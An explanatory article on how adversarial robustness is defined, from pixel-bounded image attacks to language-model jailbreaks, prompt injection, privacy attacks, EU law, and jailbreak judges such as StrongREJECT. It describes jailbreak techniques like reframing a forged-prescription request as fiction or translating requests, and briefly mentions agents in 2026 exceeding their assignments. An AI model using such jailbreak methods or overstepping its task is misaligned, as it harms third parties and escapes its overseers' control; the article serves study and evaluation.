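# Defining adversarial robustness when harmful outputs and privacy count as well as misclassification

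## The classical definition of adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep behaving as it should when someone, called the adversary, chooses its inputs to make it fail. The subject developed around image recognition in the 2010s, after researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify what a picture showed. In that setting the term took on a narrow mathematical meaning, which requires the network's answer to stay correct under every change to the input up to a fixed small size. Researchers and developers now use the same term for chatbots and other general-purpose systems, where the worry is that a user, or a document planted by a stranger, will make the system give dangerous instructions, produce forbidden content, take wrong actions or reveal somebody's private data. The narrow definition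 does not cover these failures.

### Small changes and wrong labels

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For a colour image, x is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each of three colours, and the labels might include "frog" and "ship". Training adjusts the classifier's numerical parameters until its labels mostly match those that people gave to a large set of examples.

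Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for a correctly classified image altered very slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. They framed the search for one as an optimisation problem in which, given a classifier f, an image x and a wrong label l, the goal is to find the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l and x + r is still a valid image. They could not solve this exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution, and for every network and sample image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits barely readable, but changes found by their method, roughly one-sixteenth as large, reduced accuracy to zero. Other networks trained on different data also misclassified many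 of the altered images, so a quirk of one network cannot explain the errors.

These results broke an assumption that had seemed too obvious to test. A tiny change does not turn a picture of a car into a picture of something else, so it should not change the label either. The classical definition makes a requirement out of that assumption. If y is the correct label of x, the classifier is robust at x when

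f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ its size and ε the largest size allowed. Researchers measure size with a norm, most often the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 lets the adversary change every value in the image by up to eight steps. The other common choice is the ℓ2 norm, which measures the Euclidean length of the change. Because the requirement covers every allowed change, a single successful change refutes it, but no number of failed attempts proves it.

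### A linear example

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs and computes a score, which is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. It outputs "ship" if the score is positive and "frog" if it is negative. Some of the weights are 0.01 and the rest are -0.01. A picture of a ship scores 0.2, and this distance from zero is its margin.

With ε = 8/255, about 0.0314, an adversary who knows the weights lowers every input that has a positive weight by ε and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. This assumes that all values stay within the brightness range. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0314 × 0.01, or 0.000314, but a thousand of them lower it by about 0.31, from 0.2 to −0.11, which changes the label to "frog".

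Random changes of the same size would hardly have mattered. The effects of a thousand changes with random signs mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.01, a twentieth of the margin. Testing a classifier with noise therefore shows little about what an adversary can do. The result also depends on the bound and the number of inputs. At 5/255 the score can move by only 0.196, so the classifier meets the requirement for this picture, but at 6/255 it fails. With 100 weights instead of 1,000, and the same margin, the largest possible shift at 8/255 would be 0.03.

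The reasoning comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the score can move by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of weights. With more inputs, the effect of the change grows even though its size in the ℓ∞ norm stays the same. They tested this on a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error; at ε = 0.25 the error rose to 99%. They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear functions, but this is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption on actual networks and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions, with more non-linearity along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The calculation is therefore exact for a linear classifier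 but at best an aid to intuition for a deep network.

### Robust risk and robust accuracy

The requirement so far concerns one image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, extended it to a whole classifier. Let θ stand for the parameters, S for the set of allowed changes and L for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The robust risk is

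ρ(θ) = E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the maximum runs over every δ in S and the expectation E over labelled examples (x, y) drawn from the data. In words: for each example let the adversary do the most damage the bound allows, then average the damage. If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the robust risk is the share of examples on which some allowed change produces an error, and robust accuracy is the remaining share. Suppose a classifier labels 94 of 100 test images correctly and an adversary can find a damaging change for 19 of those 94. Its ordinary or "clean" accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy 75%.

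Developers can also use the formula to train a classifier. They search for a damaging change to each training image, train the classifier on the changed image, and repeat. Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the image back inside the bound whenever a step takes it outside. They reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

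Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so testers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might have caused more errors, so reported robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. The gap has often been large. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported. In response, RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ran the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack, on every entry. In its listing of late 2020, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy had a robust accuracy of 0.00% at ε = 8/255. The method of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04%, and the leading entry had 65.87%.

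The best figure since then is 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a catalogue of the leaderboard's models. The model dates from 2024 and uses the technique introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024). *MeanSparse* also reports 78.21% against projected gradient descent alone, about three points higher, which gives a fair idea of how much the choice of attack matters even in a careful evaluation. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a close 74.97% with a different kind of network. So on one of the simplest benchmarks in the field, the best classifier still fails on about one image in four when the images are altered in ways most people would barely notice.

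### What made the definition workable

Researchers could compare results for more than a decade because the classical definition depends on a correct label, a bounded set of inputs and an error that anyone can count.

The correct label comes from the dataset. If a picture is labelled as a ship, the same label holds for every altered version as long as ε is small, so no one has to look at the millions of altered images that an attack generates. The bound also limits the adversary to a definite set of alterations. An algorithm can search that set, two defences can be tested on it, and for some classifiers it is possible to prove that it contains no error. Counting errors is mechanical because the classifier's label either equals y or does not, so two laboratories that run the same attack on the same model will get the same percentage.

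Most of the early criticism concerned the bound on how much an adversary may change an input. Gilmer and colleagues inferred a common set of rules from more than fifty papers on defences. Under these rules, the adversary receives a randomly drawn image and may change it only within a small norm. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to follow these rules and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, since the viewers do not mind. A spammer composes an image from scratch. The literature's favourite example was a stop sign with subtle markings that fool a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.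 They added that the norm is a poor measure of what people see. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, but for most images it is a large change under the norm.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed dropping the bound. In the contest it describes, a defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and an attacker with full access to the model may submit any image. The attack succeeds if a panel of people agree unanimously that the image shows, say, a bird and the model answers "bicycle". The model may abstain on anything suspicious, but it must classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, so a model that always abstains cannot win. A defence that remained unbroken for 90 days would win the main prize. Without the bound, there is no nearby original image to supply the label, so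 people must label each attack, and the task has to be simple enough that they will agree.

Defenders of the small-change problem can reply that it is a necessary test, though not a sufficient one. An unrestricted adversary can also make small changes, so a classifier that fails under them also fails the harder test. Brown and colleagues in effect accepted this, since two of the three fixed attacks in their warm-up round worked by altering pixels. Mądry and colleagues had made the modest claim that robustness of this kind is an "important stepping stone" towards fully resistant models. The argument is sound wherever the bound is tight enough that the correct label stays the same. It does not settle how much accuracy a developer should give up to pass the test, and the loss is considerable. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 models average 7.59 percentage points less clean accuracy than ordinary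 models of the same or a closely related architecture. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a sign classifier that does worse on real signs in exchange for resistance to imperceptible changes.

There is now direct experimental evidence that the test is not sufficient. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the four would confidently disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two disputed categories. Each classifier matched a participant's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. But exactly one classifier of the pair agrees with the participant on every picture,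 so the four had to average about half, and the only finding is that none did much better than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so resistance to small changes had not given these models human categories.

### From labels to free text

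A language model takes a text prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives p(r | x), the probability of the whole response r to the prompt x. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, and the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs unless the developer removes the randomness. In a working product, the prompt also contains text besides the user's message, such as standing instructions from the developer, earlier parts of the conversation, and documents or web pages that the software has fetched.

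After first training a model on large amounts of text, developers train it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour. Safety training is the part of this that concerns dangerous or forbidden requests. It makes the model more likely to refuse such requests, while other responses become unlikely but remain possible. It works best on prompts that resemble those used in training. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. Prompt injection means placing instructions in the model's input that override those of the people it is supposed to work for. An attacker often hides these instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page a user wants summarised. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but is more often the victim in a prompt injection.

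The bound, one of the three supports, applies only imperfectly to text. An adversary can be limited to changing a few characters or words, but inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewording can preserve it. A jailbreaker also doesn't need to start from someone else's prompt. Brown and colleagues had already shown how to run a test without a bound, provided that people can agree on the right answer. Errors can still be counted in text if someone can judge whether each response is an error.

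The classical definition relies on a correct label, which open-ended text generation lacks. Thousands of different letters would satisfy a user who asks for a complaint to a landlord. If the user asks how pin-tumbler locks work, a full explanation, a partial one and a refusal may each be acceptable, depending on who runs the service and for whom. Without a correct label, y in the equation f(x + δ) = y is undefined. Anyone testing such a model must therefore first specify which responses count as failures. The makers of CIFAR-10 had already made that decision for their dataset when they labelled the images.

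## A wider definition of adversarial robustness

What counts as a failure depends partly on the adversary's goal. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by that goal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their taxonomy as voluntary guidance and as a common vocabulary for later standards. They use "robustness" to mean a system's ability to withstand attacks on its security and privacy.

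### What an adversary may want

Vassilev and colleagues name three objectives for attacks on classifiers and other predictive systems. An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system, for example by making it do far more computation than usual. An attack on integrity makes the system fail at its task and produce what the attacker wants. Examples include the altered images of the classical literature and a hidden instruction in a web page that makes an assistant give its user a false summary. An attack on privacy obtains information the attacker has no right to, such as records from the training data, a confidential document that the system can look up, or the model's parameters. Security engineers would normally call the theft of parameters a breach of confidentiality, but the taxonomy follows the machine learning literature, which tends to treat it as a privacy attack.

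For generative systems they add misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use. A jailbreak is the standard example. The system may work very well for its user, such as by giving clear and accurate instructions for making a poison, while the harm falls on other people. A classifier that can only answer "frog" or "ship" offers little to misuse, which is probably why the list for predictive systems has no such category.

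The failures that worry people about chatbots fit these objectives unevenly.

| Failure | NIST objective | What the objective leaves out or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted output (the provider or deployer forbids it) | Misuse enablement | Leaves out rules with no technical safeguard behind them |
| Harmful output (it would help or cause injury) | Misuse enablement, if the owner restricts it | Leaves out harmful output that no restriction covers |
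| Incorrect output (wrong for the legitimate user's task) | Integrity | Leaves out mistakes that no adversary caused |
| Private information | Privacy | Adds trade secrets such as the model's parameters |

Harmful output fits worst because Vassilev and colleagues define misuse by the owner's restrictions, without specifying which uses an owner should restrict. They leave this open because attackers often use the same techniques whatever the safeguard is meant to prevent. That is sensible in a catalogue of attacks, but not in a definition of failure. If a company removes every restriction from its model, attackers have nothing to circumvent, so the model cannot fail on this count however dangerous its answers are. A definition meant to cover injury therefore has to list harmful outputs separately from restricted ones.

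None of the four failures covers availability, because an availability failure is a missing or late output. A tester can still measure it as the share of other users' requests that go unanswered during an attack.

The taxonomy classifies attacks by their aim, so one technique can appear in several categories. Prompt injection through a planted document, for example, appears under availability, integrity and privacy. Other surveys draw the boundaries differently. *On large language models safety, security, and privacy* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as correct behaviour in the absence of outside threats and security as resistance to deliberate attack. It places jailbreaks under safety, although it describes a jailbreak as the exploitation of a vulnerability. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups jailbreaks with the poisoning of training data,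 because in both cases the attacker uses data to act on a model, and it leaves classical adversarial examples to other surveys. Two organisations that both publish a rate of "security failures" may therefore be counting different events, a problem they can avoid by naming the forbidden events.

### From changed outputs to forbidden outputs

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, start from a formula general enough for classifiers and many other models. In slightly different notation, it is

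Δ(x) = max d( f(x), f(x′) ),

where the maximum runs over every x′ in C(x). Here C(x) is the set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. The formula gives the largest change in output that the adversary can cause. If the model predicts a number, d can be the difference between two predictions. For a classifier, d is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they agree. An attack that finds one damaging x′ shows that Δ(x) is at least that large, and a mathematical proof can show that it is no larger than some limit, so the true value lies between the two.

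If C(x) contains all the images within ε of x, this is almost the classical requirement, except that the formula compares the new label with the classifier's original label, while the classical requirement compares it with the correct label. A classifier that labels a ship as a frog both before and after every allowed change therefore has a perfect Δ of zero, even though all of those labels are wrong.

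With language models, both C and d cause difficulty. As Schwinn and colleagues point out, attackers face no distance limit, the usual distance measures do not capture meaning, and people disagree about which responses are harmful. If C(x) contains every possible text, Δ is also enormous for any useful model, because a question about tides and a question about tax should get very different answers. Limiting Δ would then penalise the model for answering the question it was asked. Developers instead want to limit the adversary's ability to move the system into a set of outputs that somebody has forbidden.

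*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) applies a wider definition to jailbreaks. It treats robustness "from an *alignment* perspective", in which unwanted behaviour is broader than misclassification. The adversary starts with a harmful request and may rewrite it freely, and need not hide the changes or preserve the meaning. The only limits are the maximum length of the prompt, the system's own guardrails and the parts of the prompt that users cannot change. Zhou, Li and Wang replace the correct label with an assumed scoring function that rates each response by how well it agrees with human preferences. The adversary looks for the rewording that makes the worst-scoring response most likely, and the defender adjusts the system so that a refusal stays likely even against that rewording.

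This has the same worst-case structure as the robust training of Mądry and colleagues, except that refusal replaces the correct label. It works because the model should refuse every request in the exercise. But when ordinary and dangerous requests arrive mixed together, nobody has sorted them in advance.

### A definition that holds all the clauses

The definition below is a synthesis of these sources and appears in none of them in this form. A system is adversarially robust, relative to a class of adversaries, a budget b, a set of tolerances and a usefulness floor u, when

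Fᵢ(a) ≤ tᵢ for every adversary a in the class who stays within b, and for every i, and U ≥ u.

Each Fᵢ is a failure measure for one requirement, such as the share of dangerous requests for which the adversary gets a harmful answer. The tolerance tᵢ is the highest acceptable value of Fᵢ. The budget limits the adversary's queries, computation, time or money. U measures how well the system serves requests from people who are not attacking it. It needs a minimum because a system that refuses everything would meet all the other conditions. The minimum accuracy in the image contest of Brown and colleagues prevented the same problem.

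Suppose a company runs a homework assistant and defines its adversaries as people with ordinary accounts who can send up to 50 messages in pursuit of each request. The company tests 400 requests for dangerous instructions and tolerates harmful answers to at most 1% of them. If the testers obtain harmful answers to six requests, the rate is 1.5% and the assistant fails. With a limit of ten messages, they might have succeeded on only two requests, or 0.5%, and the same assistant would have passed. Even a pass is provisional, like a robust accuracy figure, because more skilled testers might have obtained harmful answers to more requests.

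So the claim that a system "is robust" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the class, the budget, the tolerances and the floor. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerance because the acceptable risk depends so heavily on the application. Budgets are easier to find in the literature. For instance, in Wang and Luan's formal account of attacks that strip encryption or watermarks from data, the attacker maximises the chance of success within an explicit budget.

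The definition gives each requirement its own tolerance because one combined score would let a good result on avoiding slurs make up for a bad one on protecting medical records. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend evaluating each type of harm separately.

The classical definition is a special case. The system is a classifier f, and the input is a single image x with correct label y. The adversaries can add any change δ of size at most ε to the image. They know everything about the classifier and have unlimited computing power, so the budget no longer matters. The only failure measure is 1 if the classifier's label differs from y and 0 otherwise. With zero tolerance and no usefulness floor, the condition becomes f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

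For a whole test set, a tolerance of t means a robust accuracy of at least 1 − t, so even the best CIFAR-10 classifier would need a tolerance of about 25% to count as robust. U would be the classifier's clean accuracy, for which the classical definition sets no minimum.

Adversaries can also include people who act before the system is in use. Vassilev and colleagues cover attackers who poison the training data or tamper with a model's parameters. Because these attackers help shape the system, a tester has to examine the version that results from their interference.

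### Requirements on one run and on two

"No harmful answer appears" is a single-run requirement, meaning that someone who knows what counts as harmful can check it by reading one conversation. Failure is measured by how often conversations contain a violation.

Privacy often calls for a two-run requirement, which compares two runs that differ in one respect. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, and an attacker wants to find out whether Anna's record was among them. Researchers call this a membership inference attack. If the hospital treats only one disease, learning that her record was included would reveal her diagnosis. The attacker queries the model and studies its answers, which need not mention Anna. Checking whether the answers reveal anything about her requires comparing the model with a second one, trained in the same way on the same records except hers. If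 the two models give every possible response with nearly the same probability, the attacker learns almost nothing about whether her record was included. Differential privacy is the mathematical form of this requirement.

The distinction affects which safeguards can work. A filter that checks finished responses can block a harmful answer or Anna's name, but it cannot determine whether a response would have been different without her record. Testing is also harder, because retraining a large model once for each person in its data would be too expensive.

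Both types of requirement fit the general definition. For a single-run requirement, Fᵢ is the probability of an event, and for a two-run requirement, it is a distance between two probability distributions. Averaging the two would be meaningless, which is another reason to keep the tolerances separate.

Schwinn and colleagues' formula compares the response to x with the response to x′, so it requires two runs. The classical requirement needs only one run, because the output can be checked against the known correct label.

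### Stability under attack and the rate of failure

A definition of robustness can require either that an attack change a system's behaviour very little or that the system rarely fail under attack. These requirements can rank two systems in opposite orders. Suppose model A gives forbidden answers to 2% of test requests without an attack and 12% under attack, while model B gives them to 15% and 16%. Model B is more stable, since the attack raises its failure rate by one percentage point and model A's by ten. But model A is safer, because it gives fewer forbidden answers both with and without an attack.

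A rule that allowed an increase of at most five points would accept B and reject A, while a 13% tolerance on the failure rate would do the reverse. Developers could also satisfy the first rule by making their models less safe. If the developer of model A weakened the model's safeguards until it failed on 11% of plain requests, the increase would shrink to one point and the model would pass, though nobody would be better protected. The general definition therefore sets its tolerances on the failure rate itself.

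The failure rate under attack can also mislead. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of some benchmarks that treat compliance with copyright as a security property. Some developers have not restricted their models from reproducing existing text or code, and those models may copy it word for word in ordinary use. Suppose one of them reproduces protected passages in response to 90% of plain requests and 90% of requests under attack. A benchmark that records only the second figure gives a 90% success rate to an attack that did not increase copying. If the benchmark then averages copyright with its other categories, the model gets a poor robustness score because its developer chose not to restrict copying. Schwinn and colleagues object that such scores confuse a model's stability under attack with differences in design.

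A publisher might answer that copying is the same whoever asks for it and however they ask. That is a good argument for treating it as a violation in every model, but the 90% still doesn't measure resistance to attack. Evaluators can resolve this by deciding which events count as violations for the system in question, then reporting the failure rate both with and without an attack. The rate under attack determines whether the system meets its tolerance, and the difference between the two rates is the increase caused by the attack.

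Schwinn and colleagues also want researchers to start with violations that are easy to detect, such as slurs. They concede that simplified tests may miss attacks that matter in practice, because real products surround the model with filters and monitoring.

### Failures that no adversary induced

Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures "outside the context of adversarial use", such as plain inaccuracy. If a chatbot invents a drug dose in answer to a patient's honest question, the error may be fatal, but it is a reliability failure.

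The same distinction applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In 2026, some agents exceeded the scope of their assignments even though no outside attacker had manipulated them. Better resistance to manipulation would not have prevented these failures. A test in which outsiders try to take over an agent might not have revealed them either, because such a test measures the effects of hostile input.

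In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) define an adversarial attack as any input that may lead to output the developers did not intend, such as hallucinated content. They use this definition for assurance cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system meets its requirements. They count even a harmless user who hits on such an input by accident or out of curiosity as an "adversary" because, they argue, motive is often ambiguous.

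A conversation rarely shows why someone made a request, so a filter that has only the text must treat curious and malicious users alike. Accidents are also evidence about attacks, because if an innocent user accidentally triggers a forbidden answer, an adversary with the same access could have sent the same input. If no forbidden answers are tolerated, one such accident is enough to show that the system is not robust.

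The wider reading is a problem when the tolerance is above zero, because accidents and attacks occur at unrelated rates. Suppose one ordinary conversation in a million produces dangerous instructions. A service with two million conversations a day will produce about two such answers daily, but an adversary who discovers the input responsible can use it all day and share it with others. Monitoring ordinary use gives a fair estimate of how often accidents happen, but finding out what an adversary can achieve requires a deliberate search. If every input with a bad result counts as an attack, adversarial robustness means the same thing as reliability, and people can easily overlook the need for that search. Momcilovic and colleagues leave open whether an unjustified refusal counts as unintended output. If it does, a system could fail at adversarial robustness by being too cautious with a customer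 who isn't attacking it.

The narrower reading is better for setting requirements, provided that developers record accidents and treat each one as revealing a possible attack.

### Definitions in law and standards

The European Union's AI Act uses "robustness" in a different sense from machine learning researchers. Its Article 15, which covers high-risk AI systems, separates robustness from cybersecurity and puts adversarial robustness under cybersecurity. In the European Commission's *Article 15*, paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". It suggests backups and fail-safe plans and doesn't mention an adversary. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The threats it lists include poisoned training data, attacks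 on confidentiality, and adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to make a model err.

Paragraph 5 covers induced errors and stolen data fairly well, but jailbreaks are harder to place. A stranger who plants instructions in a document is clearly an unauthorised third party. A paying customer who talks a chatbot out of its safeguards has permission to use the service, though not for that purpose, and the wording leaves unclear whether the customer counts as unauthorised. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read both terms as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance. A jailbroken model may perform very well for its user, so the words "use" and "outputs" in paragraph 5 would have to cover jailbreaks. Momcilovic and colleagues cite the same paragraph as the Act's explicit requirement for protection against adversarial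 attacks, but its words "attempts" and "designed" suggest intent, which their own definition does not require.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity but sets no numerical tolerance, and it leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks. It does not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

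International standards use a third sense. ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness from 2022, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. These circumstances include attacks, but also bad weather and worn sensors. The definition is about stability, so model B, whose failure rate stays at about 15%, satisfies it better than model A. It also doesn't obviously cover privacy, since a system can leak records while its performance stays level.

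The closest legal parallel to the general definition is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, extends the prohibition beyond systems intended for this purpose to any system for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and whose provider has not put adequate safeguards in place.

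Under the recital, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden images. The provider must allow for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round the safeguards "without significant technical modification". These phrases define a violation, a class of adversaries, a rough limit on their effort and an unquantified tolerance. The recital sets no minimum level of usefulness, but it requires only measures that are reasonable for the system concerned. A deployer (an organisation or person who uses the system) breaks the prohibition only by setting out to produce the material, whereas a provider can break it by failing to guard against foreseeable misuse.

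For intimate images, the recital limits the violation to realistic depictions of an identifiable person and excludes cartoons. Someone therefore has to decide whether a picture is realistic and whether the person in it consented. No one can determine consent from the picture.

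## Deciding when an output is harmful or restricted

Measuring how often a system produces harmful or restricted outputs requires a verdict on each response. In a jailbreak test, testers start with a forbidden request, such as one for instructions on forging a prescription. An attack turns the request into a prompt that the model may be less likely to refuse, the model responds, and a judge decides whether the response is a violation. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model with written instructions.

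### What the judge compares

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", write this procedure as a function. Let P be the forbidden request, T the attack's transformation and M the model. The attempted prompt is T(P), the response is R = M(T(P)), and the attack succeeds when

Judge(R, P) = true.

The judge returns "true" if R fulfils the malicious intent expressed in P. The function does not take the attempted prompt T(P) as an input, because an attack may change the wording so much that a judge could no longer recognise the intent. If the attack hides the request for a forged prescription inside a long story about a film crew that needs a prop, a judge comparing the response with the story might count a harmless page of dialogue as a success, or dismiss usable instructions as fiction. The judge should therefore compare the response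 with the original request.

Comparing an output with the original request also shows when an attack has strayed from that request. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested 11 jailbreak methods and found some of them far less successful than their inventors had reported. Such methods typically restate, split up or repeatedly rewrite the request, and the model may end up answering a different question that it does not refuse.

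This judge decides only whether the adversary got what the request asked for. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, count an attack as successful only if the response violates the safety policy and addresses the original request. Their attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests for which both conditions hold. Requiring both is right for measuring attacks but too narrow for measuring failures. If an attempt to get a forged prescription produces a racist rant instead, the attack has failed, but the system has still broken its provider's rule against racist content.

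### Four tests on one response

A model might answer the request for a forged prescription with: "Certainly! Here is my complete guide. First, gather everything you need. Next, produce the prescription with great care. Finally, enjoy the results." Nobody could forge anything with this guide, yet four common tests give different results on it.

| Test | What the judge checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
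| Non-refusal | Whether the response lacks a refusal such as "I'm sorry" | Violation |
| Breach of written policy | Whether the response breaks a rule in a named document | Violation if the rule forbids encouraging crime; none if it forbids only instructions |
| Actual instance (HarmBench) | Whether the response really carries out the forbidden behaviour | No violation |
| Specific, usable help (StrongREJECT) | How specific and convincing the response is | Score near zero |

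HarmBench and StrongREJECT are benchmarks from 2024, each with a set of forbidden requests and an automated judge. HarmBench's judge answers yes or no. The StrongREJECT judge, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, gives a score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, and the software rescales the ratings to a range of 0 to 1. If the mock guide gets 1 for specificity and 2 for being convincing, these become 0 and 0.25, and the score is 0.125. A detailed guide with ratings of 4 and 5 would score 0.875.

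Souly and colleagues think the most serious mistake in earlier automated judges is relying on whether the model refused. They cite a paper that reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic. The paper printed the beginning of a response that seemed to give instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full responses contained nothing anyone could act on.

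To compare judges, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to prompts built with 17 jailbreak methods, and treated the median rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, as correct. A search for refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.484 on average, while the average error was 0.013 for HarmBench's judge and 0.012 for StrongREJECT's. The phrase search also tended to reverse the human ranking of the 17 methods, with a correlation of −0.394, compared with 0.819 for HarmBench and 0.846 for StrongREJECT. The raters judged how "jailbroken" each response was, and Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure usefulness to an attacker, so these figures are weak evidence of which judge is best at finding breaches of a policy.

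The disagreement is larger when refusals are left out. Huang and colleagues applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 malicious questions, sent the resulting prompts to OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, discarded the refusals and labelled 330 of the other responses by hand. A response counted as a success only if the model had understood the malicious intent and given a complete, clear and relevant answer. Their percentages imply that 73 of the 330 responses (22%) were successes. They also ran eight existing judges on the same responses. The judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark caught nearly all the successes, but only 23.61% of its positive verdicts were correct, so the success rate based on its verdicts would have been about 92%. The rate would have been about 35% with HarmBench's trained classifier and 0% with a method based on Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, which flagged nothing. The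 Llama Guard method still matched the human labels 77.88% of the time because most of the responses were failures, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to a judge's quality.

StrongREJECT's judge identified only about a quarter of the successes here, perhaps partly because the two teams were measuring different things. Huang and colleagues required a complete answer, so a response that gave nine of the ten steps for making a poison might fail their test and still be very dangerous. Their own judge matched the labels 97.27% of the time, but they had chosen the criterion for both the judge and the labels.

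A judge that applies a written policy can be stricter than any test of usefulness. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) describe a judge in which two language models argue over whether a response breaks a written policy and a third decides. They looked at cases where this judge disagreed with the human labels in existing datasets. In one, a user had asked for a fake news article that would cause panic, and the model replied that it was happy to help with that or anything else. Like the mock prescription guide, this real response is enthusiastic, but the passage they quote contains no article. The dataset labelled it "safe". Suleymanov and colleagues changed the label to "unsafe" because the policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" crimes.

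The researchers' reading of the policy is reasonable, but the relabelled cases cannot show that CourtGuard is more reliable than people. The researchers found these cases by looking where their judge and the human labels disagreed, then sided with the judge. Testing the judge would require reviewers who did not know which verdict came from the software and who also examined cases where the judge and the human labels agreed.

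### Convincing answers that are wrong

In another case from *CourtGuard*, a user asked for the steps for treating diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, and the model supplied them. The dataset label was again "safe", and Suleymanov and colleagues changed it to "unsafe" because the policy forbids presenting false information as fact. The StrongREJECT formula has no term for correctness, so precise and confident instructions for a useless treatment could receive a high score.

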